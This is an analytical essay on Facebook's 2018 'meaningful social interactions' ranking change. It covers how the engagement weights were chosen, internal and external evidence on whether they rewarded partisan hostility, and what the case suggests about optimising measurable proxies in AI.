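# Engagement ranking and partisan hostility: Facebook's 2018 feed change as evidence about proxy objectives in AI

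## How engagement ranking works and what would count as proxy failure

Social media companies use software to decide which posts each user sees first, mainly by predicting what that user will react to. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed ranking around a score it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and reshares. The company said it wanted people to see more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Its staff later reported that the change rewarded anger, and their reports became public when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents.

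Does Facebook's 2018 feed change show that optimising a measurable stand-in for people's welfare harms them? The answer depends on what exactly the company optimised and what would have happened if it had done something else. The question also matters for AI, because developers often train on something they can measure, such as a user's rating, when they can't directly measure whether an answer did somebody good. Facebook is an unusually good case to study because its feed had more than two billion users and was the subject of both internal research and outside experiments.

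### How a feed gets its order

*How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes the ranking procedure from inside Facebook. When a user opens the app, the system collects the posts that her friends, groups and pages have made since her last visit. It adds posts from earlier sessions that she never scrolled down to, and some she has seen that have since started a conversation among her friends. Together these make up more than a thousand candidates. A lightweight model cuts them to about 500, so that larger neural networks have fewer posts to process. Those networks estimate how likely this user is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The system combines each post's estimates into a single score and sorts the posts by it. A last pass adjusts the order for variety, so that she doesn't get one video after another.

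The combining step matters most here. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability that this user takes it)

Ranking by a sum of this kind is called engagement ranking, where engagement means any recorded user action, such as clicks, likes, reactions, comments, shares, and time spent. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) lists Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Twitter, and Reddit among the platforms that moved to it. Real systems often add hundreds more terms to the sum.

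Machine-learning models supply the probabilities. They learn them from records of what this user, and users like her, did with similar posts. The weights come from people. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, draws this line in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published in 2023: the sophistication of Facebook's system lay in the predictions, while staff set the value of a like or a comment by hand. Twitter worked the same way. When it released its code in 2023 the weights were not in the code at all, because the company changed them too often and kept them in a separate file, as Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

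Twitter, now X, still uses this design. In May 2026, X described its system as a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that predicts engagement probabilities, which are then weighted and combined. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the approximate weights X had published by August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it. The table applies three of these weights to two posts with invented engagement probabilities.

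| Action | Weight (X, August 2026) | Holiday photo | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Repost | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Score | | 0.016 | 0.031 |

If every weight were 1, the photo would win by 0.022 to 0.015. Under X's weights the attack scores nearly twice as high, and the reply row alone accounts for that. The same models, making the same predictions about the same user, give her a different feed because somebody chose different weights. (A doubled score doesn't mean a doubled audience, as Narayanan warns. Scores affect reach only through a long loop of users responding to what they see.)

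Staff can also adjust the ranking to reduce provocative posts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding, so the company had multiplied that predictor by 15 for posts from friends. If a friend posted the holiday photo, this change raises its score to 0.086, far above the attack's. Bier said the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but this is his own account, not a published measurement.

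### What engagement stands in for

A company may want advertising revenue, contented users and perhaps a healthier public life, but a ranker can't use these goals directly to choose which post to show a particular person. It can use engagement, because every post on the screen produces feedback within seconds. Engagement is called the proxy, the quantity that the system measures and optimises, and the target is whatever the proxy is meant to serve.

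It seems fair to judge Facebook's feed by its users' welfare, since Facebook claimed to be serving it. Lada and colleagues, engineers at Facebook, gave the primary objective as long-term value for the people using Facebook, and said the company surveyed users about which posts were worth their time and used the answers in its scoring. One could object that users' welfare was never the target. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent the attention they sell to advertisers. On that view, a feed that keeps angry people scrolling hasn't failed. The objection has some force, because a bad result for users could come from a company misled by its proxy or from one that knowingly put revenue ahead of users' welfare. A better proxy would help only in the first case.

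Economists distinguish revealed preference, what people's behaviour seems to show they want, from stated preference, what people say they want. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe such rankers as treating a user's engagement with a post as a sign that she wants to see it. But people also respond to things they strongly dislike. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, complains in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage sometimes out of agreement and sometimes out of anger, and platforms treat both as demand for more.

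The data companies prefer probably widens the gap. Quick, low-effort signals are far more plentiful than considered ones, and Narayanan cites YouTube researchers who, for that reason, chose in 2016 to train on what people watched instead of on thumbs up and down. Someone may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and linger on an angry video that she later regrets watching. The data then wrongly counts the video as a success and the reminder as a failure.

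Platforms can use data to estimate what users value instead of assuming it. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a 2020 project on Twitter, started from clicks on "See less often", an action whose meaning is fairly plain. It treats that action as a sign that the user did not value the tweet, and infers from the behaviour of millions of users how strongly other actions indicate that a user did. A retweet was better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was better than a click. X's weights of August 2026, however, count a reply five times as much as a repost. X may have had other reasons for this (a reply also rewards whoever wrote the post), but it is hard to see the number as an estimate of what readers value.

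Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of welfare. People give survey answers that flatter them, and someone can sincerely ask for a feed that does her no good. When users say they don't want the posts they engage with, that is evidence that the proxy no longer tracks something they care about, but it doesn't show that the posts hurt them.

Proxy failure means that optimising the proxy produced a worse result on the target than an available alternative would have. It is one of the problems known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure stops tracking its purpose once people optimise for it. The comparison is essential because a feed can irritate its users and still be better for them than any other feed the company could have built.

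### Measuring hostility between parties

Much of the evidence on feeds concerns one possible harm, hostility between supporters of opposing parties. Political scientists study this as affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. It is separate from disagreement over policy, since two people can agree on taxes and still detest each other's party.

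Researchers usually measure partisan hostility with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Suppose a Democrat gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 25, a gap of 50 degrees. After a month with a different feed, she gives Democrats 75 again and Republicans 27, so the gap has narrowed to 48. Many experiments report only the rating of the opposing party, and would report this change as a warming of two degrees.

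Whether two degrees is a lot depends on how much people's ratings differ to begin with. An effect measured in standard deviations (SD) is the shift divided by the normal spread of answers. If ratings of the opposing party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a two-degree shift is 0.1 SD, enough to move a person from the exact middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a shift of about this size from re-ranking feeds on X and equates it with roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling. That comparison makes the shift sound larger than 0.1 SD does, but only because the national trend is slow, at well under one degree a year.

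The meaning of an effect in standard deviations (SD) also depends on what the researchers standardised. Milli and colleagues report some effects on how hostile the posts are and others on how readers feel afterwards. An effect of 0.2 SD on the hostility of posts does not imply that anyone's feelings changed by 0.2 SD, let alone that the change lasted.

### Why hostile posts score well

The best-known evidence that hostility draws engagement comes from Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021). For *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, they gathered 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. They counted each post's mentions of politicians from either side and of labels such as "leftist" or "conservative". Then they estimated how those counts were related to shares and retweets, controlling for the account's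 follower count and for links and pictures.

Each additional word about the opposing side was associated with a rise of about 67% in sharing. Words about the author's own side made no reliable difference. Emotional language, which earlier research had treated as the main driver, was linked to a much smaller rise of about 14% for each negative word. Users shared posts that mentioned only opponents more than twice as often as posts that mentioned only the author's own side. Angry reactions on Facebook slightly more than doubled with each additional word about the opposing side.

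Rathje and colleagues explain this through group identity. Sharing is public, so it shows people's friends which side they are on. Attacking opponents is an effective way to show this in a country where dislike of the other party has grown faster than affection for one's own. Replies may work differently. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, found that users of X tended to reply to posts that clashed with their own values. In either case, the models learn to predict more comments and shares for such posts, and the weights turn those predictions into higher rankings, without anyone programming the ranker to favor conflict. Facebook's 2018 weights favored such posts because they put comments and reshares far above likes.

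The finding is weaker than its size suggests. It is a correlation, as the researchers say. Their method counts all mentions of opponents, not just attacks, and one of the most shared posts in the data was a news flash about Donald Trump's impeachment. Facebook was also already ranking by predicted engagement for most of the period, so some of those shares may reflect what the feed showed people rather than what they would have chosen.

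Piccardi and colleagues later ran an exploratory analysis of what their participants did on X in 2024. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but those expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes drew no more than moderate political ones. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, which covers American partisan accounts in 2024, confirms that hostility towards the other side is usually the strongest predictor of engagement, but not always. Expressions of solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive after the attempt to assassinate Trump and after Joe Biden left the presidential race.

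These results may be compatible. A small number of eager partisans can produce many of the shares on a politician's page, and Rathje and colleagues had no data on who was sharing. Piccardi and colleagues followed 1,256 individual users. We can be fairly confident that posts about opponents get more shares in total, but much less confident that the typical user is drawn to hostility. A ranker that learns from everyone's actions could still let the habits of a few users shape what most users see, but that needs separate evidence.

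### Four tests

For any given case to count as proxy failure, four things have to be true:

1. The company did in fact optimise a measurable proxy.
2. The proxy rose.
3. Users, or their relations with political opponents, ended up worse than they would have under an available alternative.
4. The optimisation caused the difference.

Company documents usually show whether there was a proxy and whether the company optimised it. But a real ranker has hundreds of other terms, so it can be unclear how much the proxy determined what appeared in the feed.

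There is good evidence that engagement ranking in general raises engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* collects trials in which platforms gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, or something close to it. In a Facebook trial reported in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In experiments in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But a particular change to the ranking weights may not raise the number it was designed to raise, and if it doesn't, any harm that follows needs a different explanation.

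The chronological feed is also the usual alternative in tests of harm, partly because users of some platforms can choose it. Narayanan points out that it is itself an algorithm and also favours accounts that already have a large reach, so it isn't neutral. Switching to it also changes two things at once, since people see different posts and fewer of them. Other alternatives include the ranking a company used before, the same formula with different weights, or a feed built on what users say they want. A ranking can do worse than one alternative and better than another, so anyone claiming proxy failure has to say which alternative they are using for comparison.

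Most of the dispute is about causation. The standard method is to assign users at random to different feeds and compare them afterwards. Narayanan argues that this fails for collective harms, because it works only when a feed affects just the person who reads it. American politicians, for example, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A user whom researchers move to a chronological feed still follows those politicians and reads their uncivil posts. So does the control group, so the comparison doesn't detect this effect. A null result from such an experiment therefore rules out less than it appears to. Studies of whole societies could in principle detect the effect, but they have trouble separating it from everything else that changed in the same years. Rathje and colleagues also cite research in which polarization had grown most among older Americans, the group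 least likely to use social media, which doesn't obviously help the case against the feeds.

The test of harm covers harm to a user and harm to society, and a feed can cause either one alone. A user who spends her evenings on videos she later regrets watching is worse off, though this may not affect anyone else. Another user may love a feed full of attacks on the other party, say so in every survey, and come to think slightly less of half the country. Satisfaction surveys would count the second case as a success. The feeling thermometer would detect the change, but it measures only the user's feelings, and much of the harm falls on the people those feelings are about. In that case engagement might have measured what the user wanted quite accurately, and the harm would come from an objective that left out everyone else.

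## How Facebook built its 2018 score for meaningful social interactions

Facebook publicly justified the 2018 change by saying that time with friends is better for users' well-being than passively watching video. Internally, its staff discussed another reason, which was that people had begun to comment, like and reshare less. Both reasons can be true, but a score that restores commenting doesn't necessarily improve users' well-being.

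### Why the company changed its feed

A month before the announcement, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) set out the case from well-being in *Hard Questions*, arguing that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. In an experiment at the University of Michigan, students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who spent the time posting or talking to friends. In a study the two researchers ran with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The improvements were larger when the other person was a close friend.

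This research links well-being to only some kinds of interaction. In the study with Kraut, people benefited from interacting one to one, but not from broadcasting status updates alone. In another study that Ginsberg and Burke cite, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, though the cause was unknown. None of the results they describe concerns strangers arguing under a news story. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a feed producing more likes, or more comments between strangers, would be good for people.

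Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change on 11 January 2018. In his post, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, he said he expected "the time people spend on Facebook and some measures of engagement" to go down. But he wrote that the remaining time would be more valuable, and that this would be good for the business in the long run. According to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), the company was reducing "non-advertising content" from publishers and brands, meaning what they posted without paying.

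Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, gave more detail the same day in *Bringing People Closer Together*. He wrote that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher. His examples were a friend asking for advice, a friend asking for travel tips, and a news article or video "prompting lots of discussion". He also recommended live video to publishers because it drew six times as many interactions as ordinary video, and promised that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. So from the first day "meaningful" covered both a conversation between two friends and a crowd talking under a celebrity's post, although the research on well-being was only about conversations between friends.

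Inside the company, people worried that users were becoming less active and would eventually leave altogether. Hagey and Horwitz, who investigated the leaked documents for the Wall Street Journal, report that comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017. What staff called "original broadcast" posts, such as the paragraph and photo someone puts up when a dog dies, had been declining for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined", and their best guess was that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

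If that guess was right, the same change would serve both purposes. In one internal training video, an employee argued both that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn its users into zombies with too much video and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The public reason may therefore have been sincere. But the company could see within days whether comments had recovered, while it might need years to see whether users were better off.

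### A month to choose the weights

Facebook decided in November 2017 to make meaningful interactions the goal of its News Feed team, and wanted a working score by the end of the year. In a note dated 21 December 2017, the employees responsible asked how they could use "rigorous research and science" to decide, "in a little over one month", how much a like should count relative to a comment. Metz, who read the leaked notes for CNN, reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that they used surveys, experiments on users and their own judgement.

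The surveys went to more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries and asked what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The main finding was that people cared more about who interacted with them than about how. On this evidence, a close friend's comment had more in common with a close friend's like than with a stranger's comment. Staff used this result to adjust how much the score depended on the relationship between the two people. Many respondents also put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the person resharing and that person's friends.

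Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note contains no mention of asking anyone about the content of posts or their comments. This seems to me the largest gap in the exercise. "I'm so sorry for your loss" and "You people are ruining this country" are both six-word comments, and both would fall into the same category in a survey about kinds of feedback.

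Facebook's own researchers later asked a more open question about what makes an interaction meaningful. In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today’s Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues, including Burke and Kraut, had more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan describe a recent social interaction in their own words. The interactions people called meaningful had an emotional, informational or tangible impact. A comment count measures how many comments people wrote, but not whether they had such an impact or whether it was good.

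Facebook also had data from experiments in which some posts got "a little more likes" and others "a little more comments". Staff used these data to predict how many more original posts people would write, given the feedback on their earlier posts. This was a sensible way to find out which feedback keeps people posting, and the company was worried about the decline in posting. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus's (2021) account of the documents for the Washington Post, describes the same reasoning: interaction from friends encouraged a user to post more, which gave the friends more to respond to. But a comment's high value therefore partly reflected its power to prompt more posts, and hostile comments can also prompt people to write more, as when someone responds to one with three furious replies.

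Facebook set the rest of the weights by judgement. Some predated MSI. Earlier in 2017, Facebook had made each reaction emoji ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") worth five likes, on the theory that picking an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like" and signals a stronger feeling. In public the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Merrill and Oremus also found that Facebook tended to set very high weights on new features that it wanted people to adopt. There is no reason to expect a weight chosen to encourage adoption to match what the action is worth to users.

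Facebook told Metz that it based the score on "a significant amount of internal and external research" and that, before launch, it ran three tests of the score at different strengths on a subset of users. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, thought a change of this size needed thousands of different tests. He also doubted that one idea of a social network would fit every country. In Myanmar, for example, people used Facebook more as a news service than as a place for friends.

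### The weights and what they rewarded

For the first half of 2018, staff settled on these points, as Metz gives them:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant containing at least about five different words or, for messages and shares, a photo or video. (Hagey and Horwitz list event replies differently, at 5 or 30 points depending on the kind of reply, but this doesn't affect anything below.) Facebook then multiplied the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 if they were only members of the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

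The relationship multiplier matched the surveys, in which respondents cared most about who was interacting with them. The points for each type of interaction matched them less well. A reshare with a sentence of commentary earned the maximum, although many respondents had said they didn't much value being reshared. The type of interaction could also outweigh the relationship. A long comment earned thirty times as many points as a like, while the closest relationship, if its multiplier was 1, counted only a little over three times as much as a stranger. A long comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends.

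Two hypothetical posts show the effect. One is a family photo that only friends respond to, with an assumed multiplier of 1. The other is a partisan post that draws responses from strangers.

| | Family photo | Partisan post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, 1 point each | 40 likes: 40 | 10 likes: 10 |
| Reactions, 5 points each | 6 "love": 30 | 10 "angry": 50 |
| Long comments, 30 points each | 2 comments: 60 | 20 comments: 600 |
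| Total before multiplier | 130 | 660 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | 130 | 198 |

The photo got 48 responses, all from friends, and the partisan post got 40. The partisan post still scores 50% higher, even after losing 70% of its points because its responses came from strangers.

Much of the press coverage in 2021 concerned the "angry" emoji, which Facebook eventually reduced to zero points. Making that change in this example lowers the partisan post's score from 198 to 183, still well above the photo's. The result depends mainly on the comments. To put the photo ahead without changing any other original weight, Facebook would have had to cut a long comment from 30 points to below 13, or cut the multiplier for strangers to below 0.2.

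Merrill and Oremus cite a 2020 document that counted 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At the 2018 weights, and ignoring the multipliers, angry reactions supplied less than 2% of the points from those three sources. These figures also suggest that the angry emoji was not the main source of the problem, though it could still have mattered a good deal for particular posts, since angry reactions were not spread evenly.

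Whether the heavy weight on comments favored partisan material depends on which posts people comment on. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that comments on news followed a strongly U-shaped pattern, with more at the extremes than in the middle, while reshares showed this pattern only weakly. The paper suggests that a high weight for comments may have increased consumption of more extreme and lower-quality sources. This is an inference from engagement patterns, as the study did not observe the ranking itself.

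### A goal for staff and a formula for ranking

The totals in the table count interactions that have already happened. Facebook used this form of MSI to measure success. When a team tested a product change, it could check whether users in the test produced more points than users outside it. An internal plan for a later experiment lists MSI among the "core growth metrics" for judging the result, along with sessions, the number of visits people make.

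Facebook has to rank a post before the user sees it, so the ranking uses predictions of how the user will interact with it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan used Facebook's public descriptions and the leaked documents to reconstruct how MSI probably worked within the ranking system. The score was the usual weighted sum of predicted probabilities, with the MSI points as weights and an adjustment for how close the user was to whoever posted. Suppose a user has a 40% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of writing a long comment. The like contributes 0.4 points (0.40 × 1) and the comment 0.6 (0.02 × 30), so the comment adds more to the score even though it is much less likely.

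The ranking also contained terms with no counterpart in the simple point count. One, downstream MSI, boosted posts that models predicted would draw comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. The plan for the later experiment proposed removing a model of this kind from ranking while still using MSI to judge the outcome. This shows that Facebook could change what the ranker favored without changing the goal, though the staff making the change would still have to answer for any fall in MSI.

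Narayanan finds the adjustment for closeness the odd part of the formula. If users really engage more with their friends than with brands, the models should learn this from the data. He concludes that Facebook added the adjustment by hand, deliberately accepting less engagement now in the hope of more satisfied users later. This counts in the company's favor and against the idea that MSI was only a way to get more clicks.

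But people are not always close to their Facebook friends. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal presentation from May 2018 in which an employee argued that ranking had weakened the meaning of "friend". The employee reasoned that adding another friend has little downside because the feed hides posts from people with whom a user shares no interests, so "friend" comes to mean someone who might one day share something interesting. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, a score that gives friends full credit also gives it to many acquaintances.

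Accounts differ on how new MSI was. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that it was not a "sea change", because the company had considered likes, comments and shares before. Mosseri said the same about the earlier signals in his announcement, and the fivefold weight on reactions predates the score. But Zuckerberg called it a "major change", and he had given product managers a new goal of helping people interact instead of helping them find relevant content. Hagey and Horwitz count it among the biggest changes Facebook ever made to the feed.

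Both descriptions seem fair, but Facebook's has a consequence the company may not have intended. If Facebook was already ranking by engagement in 2017, then comparing the feed before and after January 2018 compares two versions of engagement ranking, the later of which gave more weight to comments and to closeness. Harm from the change would be evidence against those weights, and only indirectly against engagement ranking itself.

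### What the score achieved

By the company's own measures, MSI mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests run in August 2018, MSI slowed the "free fall" in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz read an internal research note from November 2019 that called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, worldwide and in the United States and Canada. Daily users, revenue, and likes and comments between users all rose.

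Comments fell more slowly in one account and rose in the other. Both can be true if the 2019 note compared users who had the new ranking with users who did not, as company tests normally do, because comments can decline in both groups and still be higher in one. The proxy would then have been higher with the new ranking than without it, which is the comparison that matters for proxy failure.

Accounts differ on whether time spent rose or fell after the change. Hagey and Horwitz write that it declined, as Zuckerberg had forecast, but the 2019 note lists the time users spent looking at their feeds among the increases. The two accounts may measure different things, since people could spend longer in the News Feed but less time on Facebook as a whole, for instance by watching fewer videos elsewhere in the app. They may also cover different dates. Neither gives the size of the change, so there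 is no way to choose between them. This matters because Zuckerberg had presented the loss of time as the trade-off for a better feed. If time in the feed and revenue both rose, Facebook gave up less than he had led people to expect.

On 31 January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that changes to Facebook had cut time spent by "roughly 50 million hours every day", as Nieman Lab reported. That is about a minute and a half a day for each of two billion users. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, wrote that the company presented this much-quoted drop as a sign that its feed changes were working. But Zuckerberg's statement came less than three weeks after the MSI announcement, and Mosseri had said that the updates would arrive over the following months, so most of the reduction probably came from something other than the MSI change.

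The gains were also uneven. In April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was "hurting" the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. They responded by relying on MSI less and recommending more video. By the end of September, Facebook was combining MSI with "appropriate amounts of video" in 11 countries, which staff called a "more balanced strategy". Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased visits, and that better ranking of public content would do more.

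The change was supposed to protect people from passive video. Metz, describing the note, gives the loss of daily users as the reason for bringing video back. Users in India may have got more out of video than Americans did, as Zuckerman's remark about Myanmar might suggest, but Metz mentions no finding about well-being. When the two reasons for MSI conflicted, Facebook seems to have put usage first.

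All of these internal results call for some caution because the public record is incomplete. Haugen shared more than 1,300 documents, and *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists the ones that Gizmodo has published after review. They include several of the notes explaining MSI, but Gizmodo withheld the first and third parts of the main series as too sensitive. Outsiders depend largely on a few journalists' reports on the documents for the choice of weights and the results of the tests.

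Facebook did not keep favoring posts from friends over video. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ruled that US regulators had failed to prove that Meta, formerly Facebook, held a monopoly in personal social networking. According to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, he ruled this way partly because Meta's platforms had come to focus on videos suggested by an algorithm instead of posts from friends.

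## What Facebook's staff found after the change and what the company altered

The new score kept comments and daily use higher than they would otherwise have been. But Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had gone down.

This is the internal evidence that comes closest to measuring users' welfare, because staff asked users directly. But it is thin, since Hagey and Horwitz give no percentages and mention no comparison group. Anger is also only one possible reason for the answers. Facebook had just cut back news and video, and some users must have missed them. The change also did some good, according to one memo, because posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz write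 that the effects of the extra weight on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. If so, Facebook could have kept the preference for friends and dropped the rest of the change.

The company may have had better data, because the leaked papers include one titled *Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout*. In company testing, a holdout is normally a group of users who stay on the old version, so surveying that group could separate the effect of the change from the effects of other events in 2018. Cameron and colleagues describe the paper only as a look at users' overall response.

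### Complaints from publishers

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive material was doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care had trouble getting seen. If only one in ten of the comments on the post was long enough to count as "significant", those 1,600 comments earned as many points as 48,000 likes, before any adjustment for how well the people knew each other.

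BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But if it only wanted its traffic back, it had no need to tell Facebook that its own worst posts were its most successful ones. It was also embarrassing for Peretti to admit that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Facebook's researchers investigated the complaint. Metz read a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" Its author found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. The author then examined 13 other popular publishers and sites and concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed.

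This is better evidence than the email because it covers publishers that hadn't complained. But it looks like a correlation, since a post that reaches more people will collect more negative comments and more clicks, whatever its tone. MSI also gave no points for clicks. Attributing the pattern to the 2018 change would require knowing whether it was weaker in 2017, and Metz mentions no such comparison.

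Other staff found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new score favored. A team of data scientists cited Peretti's complaints and wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", meaning politics and news.

### Parties that changed what they posted

According to the November memo, some publishers would "take the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". If they did, the score would do harm in a second way. A ranker can only choose among existing posts, but publishers and politicians can see which of their posts get comments and shares, and over time they can write more like those.

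The main evidence that this happened is an internal report of April 2019, written after Facebook researchers met political parties in Europe. Several parties told them that the 2018 change had made politics worse. They said engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had fallen dramatically, so they were publishing far more negative ones. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

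Politicians have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks. But these were professionals whose job was to notice what spread, and parties with very different politics in several countries gave much the same account.

The Polish claim is the easiest to check against outside data. A 2021 Washington Post report from Warsaw, carried by Stars and Stripes, included an analysis by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, of the major parties' public posts. Earlier, a mix of positive and negative posts had done well, but after 2018 negative posts were more likely to be widely shared. This supports the parties' account of what spread.

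Batorski's findings on what the parties posted fit Facebook's report less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, well before MSI. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Facebook's report doesn't name the party that went to 80% negative, so it could be a third one. Batorski also covered only official pages, and much of the fighting happens on unofficial ones. Still, the public data don't confirm that the large Polish parties became more negative because of the change.

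Smaller parties described the same incentive but differed in how much they regretted it. Anna Sikora, who ran social media for the left-wing Razem, said that quoting an opponent's stupid remark reached lots of people, while posts without "blood" rarely got beyond existing supporters. The far-right Confederation was content. It held only 11 seats in parliament but had 664,000 Facebook followers, more than any other Polish party, and the head of its social media team credited Facebook with about 70% of its electoral success. Its supporters were also younger and more active online than most, which would have helped it under almost any ranking.

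Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. Facebook introduced MSI during that period, but the separatist crisis began before MSI and could easily explain the increase.

### Taking the "angry" reaction out of the formula

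The effects of Facebook's changes to the formula are better evidence on cause than any of these complaints. The best-documented change concerns the "angry" reaction. Staff had doubts about the reaction's weight from the start. In a screenshot from the leaked papers, described by Nieman Lab (2021), one employee asked whether counting each reaction as five likes would produce "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". A colleague answered that it was possible.

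The table gives the value of a reaction in likes over the next three years, according to Merrill and Oremus.

| When | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| About 1 October 2020 | 0 | 2 |

(Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a critique of Merrill and Oremus's article, has only "angry" falling to 4 in 2018. But Metz reports that all reactions still carried the same weight in December 2019, which agrees with the table.)

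In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts that the company classed as toxic, as misinformation about politics or health, or as low-quality political news. They also found that political figures were exploiting the reaction. Some users clicked "angry" to show that they disliked a post, as Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged, but the ranking system counted these clicks in favor of showing similar posts more often.

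In July 2019 staff proposed counting several reactions, including "angry", as a single like or as nothing. The plan was stopped at the last minute before it went worldwide. An employee later wrote that caution had won "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types and hence different emotions". One argument for caution, which staff raised in the debate, was that anger is a core human emotion and that posts which provoke it may be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. In 2020, new research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends. Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight, and by July it was choosing between 0 and 0.5. According to Metz, staff asked the communications department which number would be "more externally defendable".

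After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Users' activity didn't change.

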